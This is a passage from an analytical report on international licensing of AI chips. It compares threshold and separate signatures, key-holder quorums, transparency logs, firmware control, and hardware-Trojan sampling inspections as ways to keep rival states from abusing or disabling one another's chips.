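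If A and C pooled their shares, both would learn the private key, 7, and could then sign alone. FROST lets them sign without pooling them. The key equals 3/2 of A's share minus 1/2 of C's (15 − 8 = 7). If signing a message requires twice the key, A can send 30 and C can send −16, which add up to 14. In this toy version C could work back from the 30 to A's share, so in the real protocol each state masks its contribution with fresh random numbers. The states exchange commitments to those numbers in one round and their contributions in a second, and a coordinator adds the contributions.

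Whoever draws the line knows the key, so relying on a dealer is a problem for rival governments. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation outside their protocol and describe a trusted dealer only for completeness. States that trust no dealer can each draw a random line, send every other state one point on it, and add up the points they receive. The sum of the lines is also a line, and its height at zero is the key, which nobody knows.

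### What each method costs

Checking separate signatures takes little extra room on the chip. One of Petrie's security blocks could use the same circuit to check three signatures in turn. It would store five public keys instead of one, which adds about 2,000 bits of read-only memory to a block of roughly 40,000 transistors. The licences grow proportionally more, from 64 bytes to 192 per block at each renewal.

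Separate signatures also show who signed. The chip checks a threshold signature as if a single signer had made it, so a country that receives only the finished licence has to rely on the coordinator to say who took part. With either method, it is hard to prove that a state did not sign an update. Petrie and Aarne expect that this would require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's key.

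Collusion does more lasting damage when states share one key than when each has its own. If three states in a 3 of 5 scheme pool their shares of a key, each has the whole private key and can sign alone for as long as the chips accept it. If they sign a licence with separate keys instead, they must cooperate again to sign another.

FROST would not work with the blocks Petrie designed in 2025, because they check a different kind of signature, called ECDSA. Designers would have to change the checking circuit or use one of the more complicated threshold methods for ECDSA. Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that resist quantum computers, but these are even harder to share. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit methods to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The cryptography company PQShield announced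 in *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* that it would preview a threshold version of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature. NIST scheduled another 24 preview talks for September and October. Separate signatures need none of this research, because holders can use any method the chip can check.

### Two billion signatures a day

Petrie's figures are a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day, which would require the authority to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If three states signed separately, the total would be 6 billion a day. Threshold signatures would keep it at 2 billion, but three states would have to contribute to each signature and exchange messages over two rounds.

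A single core of a modern server can produce tens of thousands of ECDSA signatures a second, so the computing is manageable. But no official can review requests at that rate, so each holder has to connect its key to a machine that signs automatically. This makes the key easier to steal than if it were kept in a safe.

Demand would also come in bursts. After a power cut, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips would send 100 million new random numbers at once. An authority built for the average load would need 72 minutes to sign them, even if it handled no other requests.

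The security blocks cause this signing load. Petrie's 2024 firmware needs one licence per chip, so a million chips on weekly licences would need fewer than two signatures a second. An extension of flexHEG rules needs only one set of signatures to cover every chip in the world.

Petrie's 2025 paper does not discuss signing in batches, but a standard technique called a Merkle tree would probably work for the blocks. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short number, and nobody can practically find two inputs that give the same number. The chip would hash its blocks' random numbers in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one number was left. The authority would sign only that number. Each block would receive the signature and ten hashes, which it would combine with its own random number, one at a time, to check that the result is the signed number.

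The authority would then sign once per chip at each renewal, or about 23 times a second across all chips. The chip would send out 32 bytes instead of 16 kilobytes, which should also reassure data centres that worry about hidden data.

But every block would then need a hashing circuit. A compact circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, has around 10,000 gates. That is about as many as the signature check, so each block would roughly double in size. Even 10,000 of these larger blocks would use only about 1% of an H100's transistors.

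The blocks would also have to limit the tree's depth. Otherwise an owner could combine the random numbers from a thousand chips and license them all with one signature. With a limit of ten levels, one signature could cover at most 1,024 blocks.

A tree with 30 levels could cover a billion blocks, enough for all one million chips. Officials could then sign by hand twice a day and lock the keys away in between. If A's and B's chips were in the same tree, A could not refuse B's licences without refusing its own. But whoever assembled the tree could leave out B's numbers, and each signer would want to know that nobody had added numbers from smuggled chips.

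### Keys that nobody can swap

For the 2025 security blocks, Petrie prefers public keys fixed in the wiring to keys programmed in afterwards, because fixed keys reduce the risk that somebody will set the wrong one by accident or on purpose. Fixed keys also protect State B, since no update can make its chips accept a different key. But nobody can withdraw a fixed key either. If a thief copies the matching private key, or its holder starts selling signatures, the blocks will accept signatures made with it for as long as the chips last.

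FlexHEG allows much more change, because in the 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues each update can alter who may approve the next one and how many votes are required. The key holders can therefore remove a stolen key or admit a new state. The 2024 firmware design also allows keys to be replaced, since a new release can carry a new public key.

But whoever controls the list controls everything else. Suppose three of five signatures are enough to change it, and the allies A, C and D remove B and E. Before the change, B and E needed to win over only one of the three for licences to be issued again. Afterwards B and E can no longer sign, so a temporary alliance has gained permanent control.

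Threshold signatures seem to avoid the choice, because the holders can change while the public key in the wiring stays the same. In the straight-line example, suppose that A, B, C and D want to drop E. They take a second line, 2x, which has height zero at position zero, and each adds that line's height at their own position to their share. The new shares, 12, 17, 22 and 27, lie on the line 7 + 5x, so the secret is still 7. If E combines its old share, 22, with A's new one, it gets 9.5 instead of 7.

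The old shares still work with each other, though. If A secretly kept its old share, 10, then A and E can recover the key, 7, and sign licences that every chip will accept. Under a 3 of 5 rule, E would need two other states that had kept their old shares. A state can prove that it has deleted its old share only if the share never left hardware that the others trust.

The chips would not detect the change. Three states could issue new shares among themselves, and B would find out when its own share stopped working. Fixing the key in the chips' wiring guarantees which key they accept, but does not determine who controls it.

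Designers could also wire in spare public keys and keep the matching private keys locked away. A one-way fuse in each block would retire the old key and activate a spare. An attacker who gained the power to authorise that step could retire every key and disable the chips for good.

### Who can expel a key holder

If every holder must agree to a change in the list, B can veto its own expulsion, and so can a state that has been selling its signature. Requiring fewer holders to agree removes the veto but makes it easier for an alliance to expel its opponents.

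| Signatures needed to change the list | Smallest group that can stop B's expulsion |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | B alone |
| 4 of 5 | B and one other state |
| 3 of 5 | B and two other states |

If licensing chips takes three of five signatures, requiring four to change the list seems best. A, C and D could still block a licence, but they would need E to make their control permanent. Two states that broke the rules could block each other's expulsion, but they would need a third to license a forbidden training run.

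Expelling a state is more urgent, but less likely to work, if one signature is enough to license a chip. The new list of accepted signers arrives as a rule update, and chips on the old rules keep accepting the old list until those rules expire. If any one state can also extend the old rules, an expelled state can keep extending them for its own chips, and the expulsion would take effect only in other countries.

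An expulsion also changes how many of the remaining members it takes to grant or block a licence. With five holders and three signatures required, either takes three states. With four holders, any two can block a licence if three signatures are still required, and any two can grant one if the requirement falls to two. The holders can avoid this by admitting a replacement in the same update, but they should agree beforehand who is next in line, or they will have to bargain over the vacancy too.

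Admitting a member needs the same high threshold as expelling one. If three states could admit new members, A, C and D might bring in two more allies and move to a 4 of 7 rule. Their bloc would then have five of the seven votes, enough to decide every licence even if it lost one ally.

A very low threshold could produce two rival lists. If two of five signatures were enough, A and C could remove B and D while B and D removed A and C, and each chip would follow whichever update it received first. If changes need at least three of five signatures, any two groups of signers share a member, so rival lists could arise only if someone signed both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each private key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting updates, though the details still need research.

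A stolen key is a simpler case, because its rightful holder wants to replace it. The rules could let a state replace its own key with fewer signatures from other states. The state would have to approve the replacement with a separate backup key, since the thief can sign with the stolen one.

### Lost keys and separate batches

If licences need signatures from three of five states and changes to the key list need four, the states can still replace one lost key. If a second key is lost before the first is replaced, the remaining three states can still sign licences but cannot change the list, so it is important to replace the first lost key quickly.

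With threshold signatures, a lost key share is easier to replace, because any three other holders can compute a new one. Separate keys fixed in the chip's wiring cannot be replaced.

Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places. Each copy guards against destruction but gives attackers another target. A state could reduce the risk of theft by splitting its backup into shares, so that an attacker would have to break into several sites.

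If a million chips were split into 20 batches of 50,000, each with the separate keys Petrie recommends, the theft of one batch's keys would expose 5% of the chips. Separate keys are awkward to use when keys are built into the wiring. Chipmakers print each layer of a chip through a patterned mask, and every new set of keys would need at least one new mask, so fewer, larger batches would cost less.

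Spreading each batch of chips over many countries would prevent one country from singling out another's chips by claiming to have lost a key. Suppose instead that one batch went entirely to B, and licences needed all five signatures. A could claim to have lost its key for that batch, which would permanently stop B's chips while everyone else's kept running.

### How the internet protects its root key

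Shared control of an important key already works in the Domain Name System, which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up names for users and can check signatures to confirm that nobody has altered the answers. These signatures form a chain that ends at a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates this key under contract to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names.

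IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (3 October 2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds the key. Seven other people each hold a share of a second key, which protects backups of the first, and five of them are needed to recover it. None of these people may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that signs the root's address data from day to day. Each of the two sites has its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists these 14 officers, the seven recovery share holders and 12 backup representatives.

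Each officer holds the key to a safe deposit box, not a share of the root key. The credentials from three boxes unlock a device that contains the whole root key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the device can destroy the key if it detects tampering. The policy publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, 11223344, so security depends on restricting physical access and on witnesses. Rival states would find this arrangement hard to accept, because both sites that hold the devices are in the United States, whose government could seize them. A licence authority would probably need a site in each key holder's territory.

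Replacing an officer is easy. Of the 21 positions that date from 2010, 17 have changed hands at least once. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records the replacement of one officer in November 2025. None of these handovers required a new root key, and an officer who gives up their deposit box key keeps nothing that can sign. PTI maintains the list of officers and a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives approves critical decisions, so officers don't vote on each other's removal. States that share licence keys would have no such committee above them.

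PTI normally uses the root key about four times a year, at ceremonies where it approves the working keys that Verisign will use for three months. A licence authority could copy this by having a quorum meet every quarter to approve working keys, which would be used to issue licences automatically. Every holder would need its own working key, because if there were only one, whoever ran it could refuse licences. The security blocks would have to check a second signature and detect when a working key had expired, but Petrie's design gives them no clock.

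Even a planned replacement of the root key can take years. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, describes one that was due to finish in October 2026. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would next change the signature method from RSA to ECDSA. Resolvers can switch to the new method because they run on software, but a security block that can check only one kind of signature could not.

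The hardware that stores the keys also becomes obsolete. Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that Verisign was changing its devices because the manufacturer was ending support. Holders of licence keys would need a safe way to move their keys to new devices, or they could lose them because of a supplier's business decision.

PTI also has a plan for losing the root key altogether. Verisign would have enough signatures in reserve for at least 33 days, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). PTI would create a new key within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days' notice to install it. PTI could not revoke the lost key, because a revocation must be signed with that key. The automatic replacement process would therefore fail, and operators would have to add the new key by hand.

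A licence authority could keep a similar reserve of signatures for designs that allow owners to store licences. But it could not let owners add keys by hand, because an owner could then add his own key and license his chips forever. If too many licence keys were lost, the chips would stop working permanently unless the designers had built in a spare key.

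## How licence decisions can be audited

Rules about who may sign licences protect State B only if somebody can check how the key holders use their keys. An auditor would need to establish which licences the authority issued, which it refused and why, whether it treated similar cases alike, and whether any key holders signed licences in secret. A licence carries signatures, but a refusal may leave no record, and only people who want to hide a secret licence have copies of it.

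### How the web exposes secret certificates

Websites had a similar problem. A web certificate is a file, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that ties a site's name to its public key. Browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Engineers at Google responded by starting Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates issued in a site's name.

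Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify how the logs work and note that the method suits any kind of data. With seven chip licences, numbered 0 to 6, it would go like this:

1. The authority submits each signed licence, and the log adds it to the end of the list.
2. The log hashes every entry and then hashes the results in pairs, as in the Merkle tree that could batch signatures. Licences 0 and 1 form a pair, as do 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, while 6 waits for the next round. The last round leaves one hash that depends on all seven licences.
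3. The log signs that hash together with the number of entries and the time. This is its signed summary.
4. To prove that licence 3 is in the list, the log supplies three hashes: one for licence 2, one for the pair 0 and 1, and one for licences 4 to 6. Anyone can combine them with the hash of licence 3 and compare the result with the signed summary.
5. To prove that it has altered nothing since an earlier summary of four licences, the log supplies the hash for licences 4 to 6. Combining it with the old summary's hash gives the new one only if the first four licences are unchanged.

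The proof that an entry is in the list stays short as the list grows. A million chips on weekly licences would add 52 million entries a year, and the proof for any one of them would take 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two lists, showing inspectors a clean one and giving a smuggler's chip a proof from another that contains a secret licence. The summaries of both lists would have valid signatures. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) warns that web logs remain vulnerable to this attack. Anyone who obtained two signed summaries with the same list length but different hashes could prove that the operator had cheated, but the inspectors and the smuggler are unlikely to compare theirs.

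Newer logs therefore use *witnesses*, independent organisations that sign a summary only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, recommends requiring a quorum of witnesses. As with rival key lists, if three of five must sign, two conflicting versions can both be accepted only if at least one witness signs both, which leaves proof of the cheating. If four must sign, at least three witnesses have to cheat, but two absent witnesses can delay every licence.

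### What a chip needs to reject a secret licence

If chips accept unlogged licences, a key holder can hide a licence by not logging it, so the chip itself has to require proof that each licence was logged. To check the proof, it would need the public keys of the logs and witnesses, a rule for how many must sign, and enough circuitry or software to compute the hashes. It would not need an internet connection, because the owner can load the proof and the licence together.

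Firmware and flexHEG processors could do this in software. Each of Petrie's security blocks would need the hashing circuit, which roughly doubles the block's size. The licences for these blocks also sign a random number that doesn't identify the chip, so a log entry would show that a block had been licensed but not which chip it was on. The variant that combines each block's identity with a running count would be much easier to audit.

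Browsers usually accept a promise that a certificate will be logged, without proof that it has been. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed, dated promise to add it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours according to *Certificate Transparency*. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from at least two log operators. If a log breaks its promise, the signed promise is evidence against it, but by then a chip could have been running for a day on an unlogged licence. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, described a newer type of log that replies only after adding the entry, which makes the reply slightly slower. A chip whose licence lasts a week can easily wait that long.

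Chrome's treatment of outdated software is a poor model for chips. Google publishes a new list of approved logs every day, and a copy of Chrome that has not been updated for 70 days stops requiring certificates to be logged. Under the same rule, the owner of a licensed chip could block updates for 70 days and then load a secret, unlogged licence. A chip could be designed to stop working instead, but whoever published the list of logs could then switch it off by withholding updates.

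Log operators gain a similar power, because a chip that requires a proof cannot run if the log doesn't supply one. The witnesses are less of a threat to B, since they sign the whole list without judging its contents and can't easily delay only B's licences. A log operator sees each entry and could reject B's. Chips should therefore accept a proof from any one of several logs. Certificate Transparency logs are already meant to be run by different organisations in different jurisdictions.

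### Someone has to read the log

Logs can reveal bad signatures but can't prevent them. Sigsum, a project that builds logs for signed software and data, aims to make every use of a signing key visible, including use by a thief or by a holder acting under duress. A speaker presenting the project at FOSDEM (2025), a software conference, assumed an attacker who controlled both the signing key and the log server, and promised only that misuse of the key would be detected.

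Detection can also fail. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare runs its own log and sells a service that monitors such logs, but it didn't notice the certificates until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) attributes this to alerts that didn't cover numerical addresses, poor filtering, and too many notices for staff to review by hand. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

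Chip licences would be harder to monitor than website certificates in one respect. A false certificate harms the website's owner, who therefore has a strong reason to look for it, but a secret licence would benefit the chip's owner, so other states would have to look for it.

They would also need a register of chips to compare with the log. If B has registered 100,000 chips on weekly licences, it should receive about 5.2 million licences a year. A total of 6 million would suggest that somebody was licensing unregistered chips or building a hidden reserve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits to keep such a register accurate. Frontier training needs so many chips that checking a sample would probably reveal any large diversion.

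### Making silence visible

Petrie and colleagues observe that a licence itself is generally enough to prove that it was issued. A refusal leaves no such proof. If A doesn't sign, B can show only that it has no licence. A can reply that B's request never arrived, or that its staff are still checking it. B could also be lying about having asked.

A log of licences alone would not show requests that were refused or ignored, so the parties could log requests too. B would submit its request to the log and get back a dated receipt. Each key holder would then have a fixed time, say 72 hours, to log either a signature or a signed refusal with reasons. If B asked to renew licences for 100,000 chips and needed three of five signatures, auditors could see from the log which key holders had signed, which had refused and why, and which had missed the deadline.

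| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | B's request, with B's own signature |
| 1 March, 16:00 | E signs |
| 3 March, 11:00 | C refuses, citing a training run above the agreed limit |
| 4 March, 09:00 | The deadline passes with nothing from A or D |

The renewal has failed with only two signatures. C has made a claim that inspectors can test. Anyone who reads the log can see that A and D have broken a duty to answer. Neither can say the request got lost, because it was in a list the witnesses signed on 1 March.

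Web certificate authorities work under comparable duties. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires them to answer requests for information within 14 days and to report their failures publicly. Since 15 June 2026, it has also required them to log an advance copy of each certificate before issuing it. Google can enforce these rules by making Chrome stop trusting an authority's certificates, but no company has similar power over a government.

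The log would have to reject junk requests, or an attacker could overwhelm the key holders with them. Certificate logs accept only certificates that trace back to a recognised authority, and a licence log could require a signature from a registered chip or owner. B should also be able to file with any of several logs, in case one log's operator is working with A.

A government may be unwilling to publish its reasons for refusing a licence if its evidence came from spies. It could log a hash of the evidence on the day it refuses and show the file to a small panel later. A matching hash would prove that the government had the file that day and didn't write it later to justify the refusal, but it wouldn't prove that the file is true.

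### Were like cases treated alike?

Because the log contains both requests and answers, an auditor can compare how A treats different countries. Suppose A refuses 90 of B's 1,000 requests and 5 of C's. It also answers C within four hours but takes 70 to answer B, just inside the deadline. This is grounds for suspicion, but companies in B may have broken the rules more often. A fair comparison would match requests by the size of the cluster, the rule at issue and the evidence available. There may be too few large training clusters in the world for an auditor to conclude much from the comparison.

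Discrimination is easier to catch when licence decisions follow a published formula. Chandra and colleagues propose one for licensing the computing power of a single AI agent. Supporters and objectors each contribute a special currency, and a side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each score 100, while one objector who gives 36 scores 36. The agent gets its licence if the supporters' score is high enough and leads by a set margin. Anyone with the list of contributions can recalculate the scores. But a separate safety judgement overrides the score, so an official could use that judgement to block the agent.

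### Proving that nobody licensed a missing chip

Suppose B reports losing 5,000 chips, and the other states suspect it is secretly running them. Proof that nobody had licensed the chips would reassure those states, but Petrie and colleagues warn that such proof is technically harder to produce than proof that a licence exists.

If licences are logged in a tree ordered by date, auditors can confirm that an entry is present with a short proof, but to show that one is absent they must read the whole log. A second tree, sorted by chip number, would make absence quicker to prove. If the entries for chips 41,206 and 41,209 are adjacent in it, there is no entry for 41,207. Auditors would still have to check that both trees held the same licences.

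If the log shows no new licences for a chip, this proves that the chip is idle only if it rejects unlogged licences, nobody has tampered with it, and its earlier licences have run out. Licences that count clock cycles fail the last condition, because whoever holds a missing chip could save them and use them at any time. For this purpose, licences need a fixed expiry date, and the chip needs a trustworthy clock.

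An extension of flexHEG rules creates a different gap because it doesn't identify individual chips. A single extension could keep all 5,000 missing chips running without any entry that lists them.

### Numbering every signature

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests numbered signatures to stop a holder's signing processor from approving conflicting rules. The numbers would also help auditors if that safeguard failed. Suppose B's signature on the stricter March rules is number 41, and B then secretly signs an extension of the January rules as number 42. B's next public signature will be number 43, and everyone will see that number 42 is missing. If B has extracted the signing key, it can hide the gap by reusing number 42 for a harmless public signature, but a leaked copy of the extension would then prove that B signed twice under one number.

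A missing number shows that B signed something but not what it signed, so B could claim it was a test. The agreement would therefore have to treat any missing number as a violation. B could also delay discovery by issuing no public signatures for months, unless the processor had to publish its latest number every day.

### How much the log can keep secret

A complete public log would help spies. It would show how many chips each owner had, when the owner added more and, if the entries gave locations, which sites to target with missiles. The timing of requests could also reveal power cuts, because security blocks need new licences after each one.

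Web certificate authorities have chosen disclosure over secrecy. Since 1 June 2026, DigiCert has logged every publicly trusted certificate it issues, and customers can no longer opt out. This does little harm to most of them, because a public website already shows its certificate to every visitor, but a military data centre has much more to lose from disclosure.

The log could instead publish a hash of each entry and keep the details for inspectors. A long random string would have to be added to each entry before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash a million possible chip numbers in about a second and look for matches. The public could still check the dates, the number of entries and whether anyone had altered the list. B could reveal the contents of its own entries to prove that A had ignored them, but only inspectors with access to the chip numbers could confirm that nobody had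 licensed a missing chip. *Aegon* (2026), a design for recording AI systems' licences to use published content, combines a similar public log with pseudonyms for the devices, though it has no prototype yet.

Totals by country would reveal less than detailed records and could still show that A refused B far more often than it refused C. But a total for a small group, such as B's three largest clusters, would effectively identify its members. FlexHEG processors could add up their own records and report only a conclusion, for instance that a group of chips did no AI work that month. Where a machine can't draw the conclusion, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the other side's representative read the detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember.

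Coarse records are weaker evidence if the owner compiles them alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a data centre could probably falsify a low-detail record of its work, for example by listing one large job as several small ones. Totals from a licence log are harder to fake because they are calculated from entries that several governments have signed. However, they count permissions to run and provide little information about what the chips did.

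### Proof of abuse does not restart the chips

Suppose B's licences last 30 days and B asks for new ones ten days before they expire. If A must respond within 72 hours and doesn't, the log shows this a week before the chips would stop. B can take the proof to its allies, the press or any appeals body the agreement provides. This may well embarrass A into signing, particularly if it had blamed a technical delay. If A still doesn't sign, the chips stop on day 30.

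Designers could make a chip accept proof of an unanswered request as a short-term licence. A would then have to refuse openly to withhold a licence, though it could still give a false reason. The logs and witnesses that supplied the proof would also become licence authorities.

B's chips accept signatures only from the key holders they already recognise, including A. B therefore can't switch to a new key holder after a dispute, whereas a website owner in a dispute with one certificate authority can buy a certificate from another the same day.

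## Ways to disable chips without the licence keys

State B's chips could stop even if every key holder signed every licence on time. A chip also needs firmware signed by its maker, circuits that do only what the design specifies and, in some proposals, a reply from a location server. Over the years, it needs repairs and new software. If State A controls any of these, it can pressure B without withholding a licence.

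### The maker's firmware key

In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key sits in the firmware. Its only protection is the *firmware signing key*, the private key that the chip maker uses to approve new versions. If A's chip company signed a version that accepts licences from A alone, the five-state quorum would no longer control any chip that loaded it. Another version could stop the chip from computing at all.

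Petrie considers theft of the maker's key and back doors secretly added by employees, mainly as ways for owners to escape licensing. A government could also order the company to sign.

B's engineers could decline to load the new firmware. But the maker could put the change in a release that also fixes a serious security flaw, and B might not notice the change. Once B installed the release, the version check that stops owners from reinstalling unlicensed firmware would also stop B from going back to the version that enforced the quorum.

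The remedy is to put firmware under shared control as well, as Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG. To know what it is signing, each state would need the source code and a build process that always produces the same file, so that its engineers could compile the code and compare the result with the maker's version. Security fixes would take longer because several governments would have to review them first.

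A single shared key would not cover all the firmware in an AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne point out that several of its components have their own firmware and come from different companies. If the network controller stopped passing data, B's training run would stop too. Some firmware is also fixed in read-only memory during manufacture, so no quorum can correct it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends key revocation in case a chip designer abuses its power to sign updates. Revocation makes chips reject a key they used to accept. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 supports this. But if the chips accepted only the designer's key, nobody could sign repairs after it was revoked, so the chips would need to accept a second key from the start.

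Petrie's 2025 security blocks have their licence keys in the wiring, where new firmware can't change them, but they rely on other circuits to send out their random numbers and bring back licences. Petrie suggests that a small processor on the chip could do this, and that its security could be less demanding because the blocks trust nothing outside themselves. Less demanding security is enough to prevent unauthorised use, since the processor can't forge a licence. But if its firmware discarded valid licences, every block's allowance would run down to zero even while the licence authority was signing normally. The quorum therefore needs to control this processor's firmware too.

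### Hidden functions

A chip may also contain a function its owner doesn't know about, as China's regulator alleged of the H20. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a *hardware Trojan*. A designer or a factory could add one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies whose contributions rival states would need to check.

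A hidden off switch needs a trigger, which could be a date, so that nobody has to send anything, or a pattern in incoming data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet, partly so that nobody can easily message many of them at once. Licensed chips can't be isolated as completely, because they regularly have to read a file from outside.

The licence itself could carry the signal to shut a chip down. A's engineers could build the checking circuit to shut down when a signature contains a certain short pattern. In ECDSA, the signature method used in Petrie's main design, the signer picks a new random number for each signature, so A could try many numbers until it produced a valid signature containing that pattern. A could then stop B's chips while signing every licence promptly and keeping a perfect record in the public log.

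FlexHEG's self-destruct mechanism would be a particularly damaging target because it disables a chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the tamper response separate from the second processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. B would still have to check that the manufacturer had followed this design.

### Open and joint designs

Publishing the design is one way to make hidden functions harder to include. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source projects for security hardware, as possible starting points. But reviewers can still miss a deliberate weakness in a published design.

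The flexHEG report describes suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. In the 1970s the NSA influenced the tables at the heart of DES without publicly explaining the choices, so for years outsiders could not tell whether the tables made the standard stronger or weaker. About fifteen years later, academic researchers published a powerful new attack, and it turned out that the tables had been chosen to resist it. However, DES's key had also been shortened, which did make the standard weaker.

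Rival states could avoid this by designing the components together and having each side's engineers justify every choice to the other's. If A proposed an unusual circuit, it would have to show why the circuit was better than the alternatives. *International Security Applications* argues that a new joint design may be most necessary for the secure enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography and engineers can't prove an enclosure correct the way they can with some software.

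Petrie and Aarne suggest that the second processor could instead be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits are configured after manufacture. Its regular structure may make unexpected changes easier to spot. The states could also load any of several configurations that do the same job, so a factory wouldn't know in advance where to put a Trojan.

These remedies suit the second processor better than the AI chip beside it. Petrie and Aarne would like the second processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would require roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. A processor that small could be open without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Existing open processors are far slower than leading AI chips, so the states couldn't replace the AI chip with one. A hidden timer in the AI chip could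 therefore stop it even if the licensing hardware had no flaws.

### Two processors that must agree

If rival blocs can't design a processor together, each could build its own. *International Security Applications* describes a device in which everything passes through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would be useless for breaking the rules, because the outputs would differ and the device would lock. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Using two processors might raise the cost from 5% of the AI chip's price to 10%.

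But this arrangement also gives each bloc an off switch. A could make its processor produce a wrong answer, and the mismatch would lock B's chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several manufacturers may make such sabotage more likely, and suggest using three processors and following the majority.

| Arrangement | Corrupt processors needed to break the rules | Corrupt processors needed to stop the chip |
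|---|---|---|
| Two, and both must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Two, and either can give permission | 1 | 2 |
| Three, with a majority deciding | 2 | 2 |

The two numbers add up to n + 1, as they do for key holders. Three processors protect B best, but only if they come from three blocs that will not act together. The circuit that compares the answers is also a single point of failure, so all sides have to trust it and the enclosure around it. *International Security Applications* suggests nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

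The report also considers having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. A would want the enclosures around B's chips to be hard to open, and B would want the same for A's. This works against tampering, but it could let A put a self-destruct mechanism around every chip in B. The report suggests keeping the bloc that made the enclosures away from the chips so that it can't exploit a back door, but that wouldn't stop a mechanism triggered by a timer. The report rejects the same swap for the second processor, because A could build flaws into the licence check and use them to restrict B's chips.

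### Testing one device in a thousand

Even a trustworthy design protects B only if the factory follows it. Inspectors can check this by grinding down a chip and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could speed this up by grinding several copies down to different layers and scanning them at the same time. Grinding destroys the chips, so inspectors can test only a sample.

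*International Security Applications* suggests extensively testing about one finished device in every 1,000. If a factory has altered n devices and inspectors pick each device with probability p, the chance that they miss all the altered ones is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 1,000 altered devices, that is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. (The flexHEG report gives the right figure but mislabels the formula for catching one as the chance of missing them all.)

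| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Inspectors would test 1,000 devices out of a million. If all of those were destroyed, the chips alone would cost $30 million, at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. To save money, the flexHEG report would allow the most thorough imaging on only some of the sample. If inspectors imaged a tenth of it, and only imaging could reveal the change, the chance of finding it would fall from 63% to about 10%.

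The 63% figure also assumes that the test always recognises an altered device. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes altered circuits that are hard to detect in the electron microscope images used for such inspections. If each test had a 50% chance of recognising an altered device, the chance of catching at least one of the 1,000 would be about 39%.

A factory may alter only part of a batch, so destroying a few chips to inspect them can't show that the rest are unaltered, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Inspectors should pick samples at random from the whole output, not accept them from the maker. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a smuggling case in which US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server company Super Micro of using fake servers to deceive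 inspectors. The fakes allegedly carried the makers' labels and serial numbers, while the real machines had gone to China.

Sampling works better against a hidden off switch than against some other attacks. A spy who wants to steal an AI model may need only one altered device, which inspectors will probably miss. But A needs to control a large share of B's 100,000 chips to coerce B. If A had altered even 10,000 of them, inspectors would almost certainly find one.

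*International Security Applications* also proposes assigning finished devices to customers at random. If 1,000 of a million devices were altered, B's 100,000 would include about 100 of them. A could interrupt a large training run by stopping those 100 at the same time, but B could remove them and continue the run.

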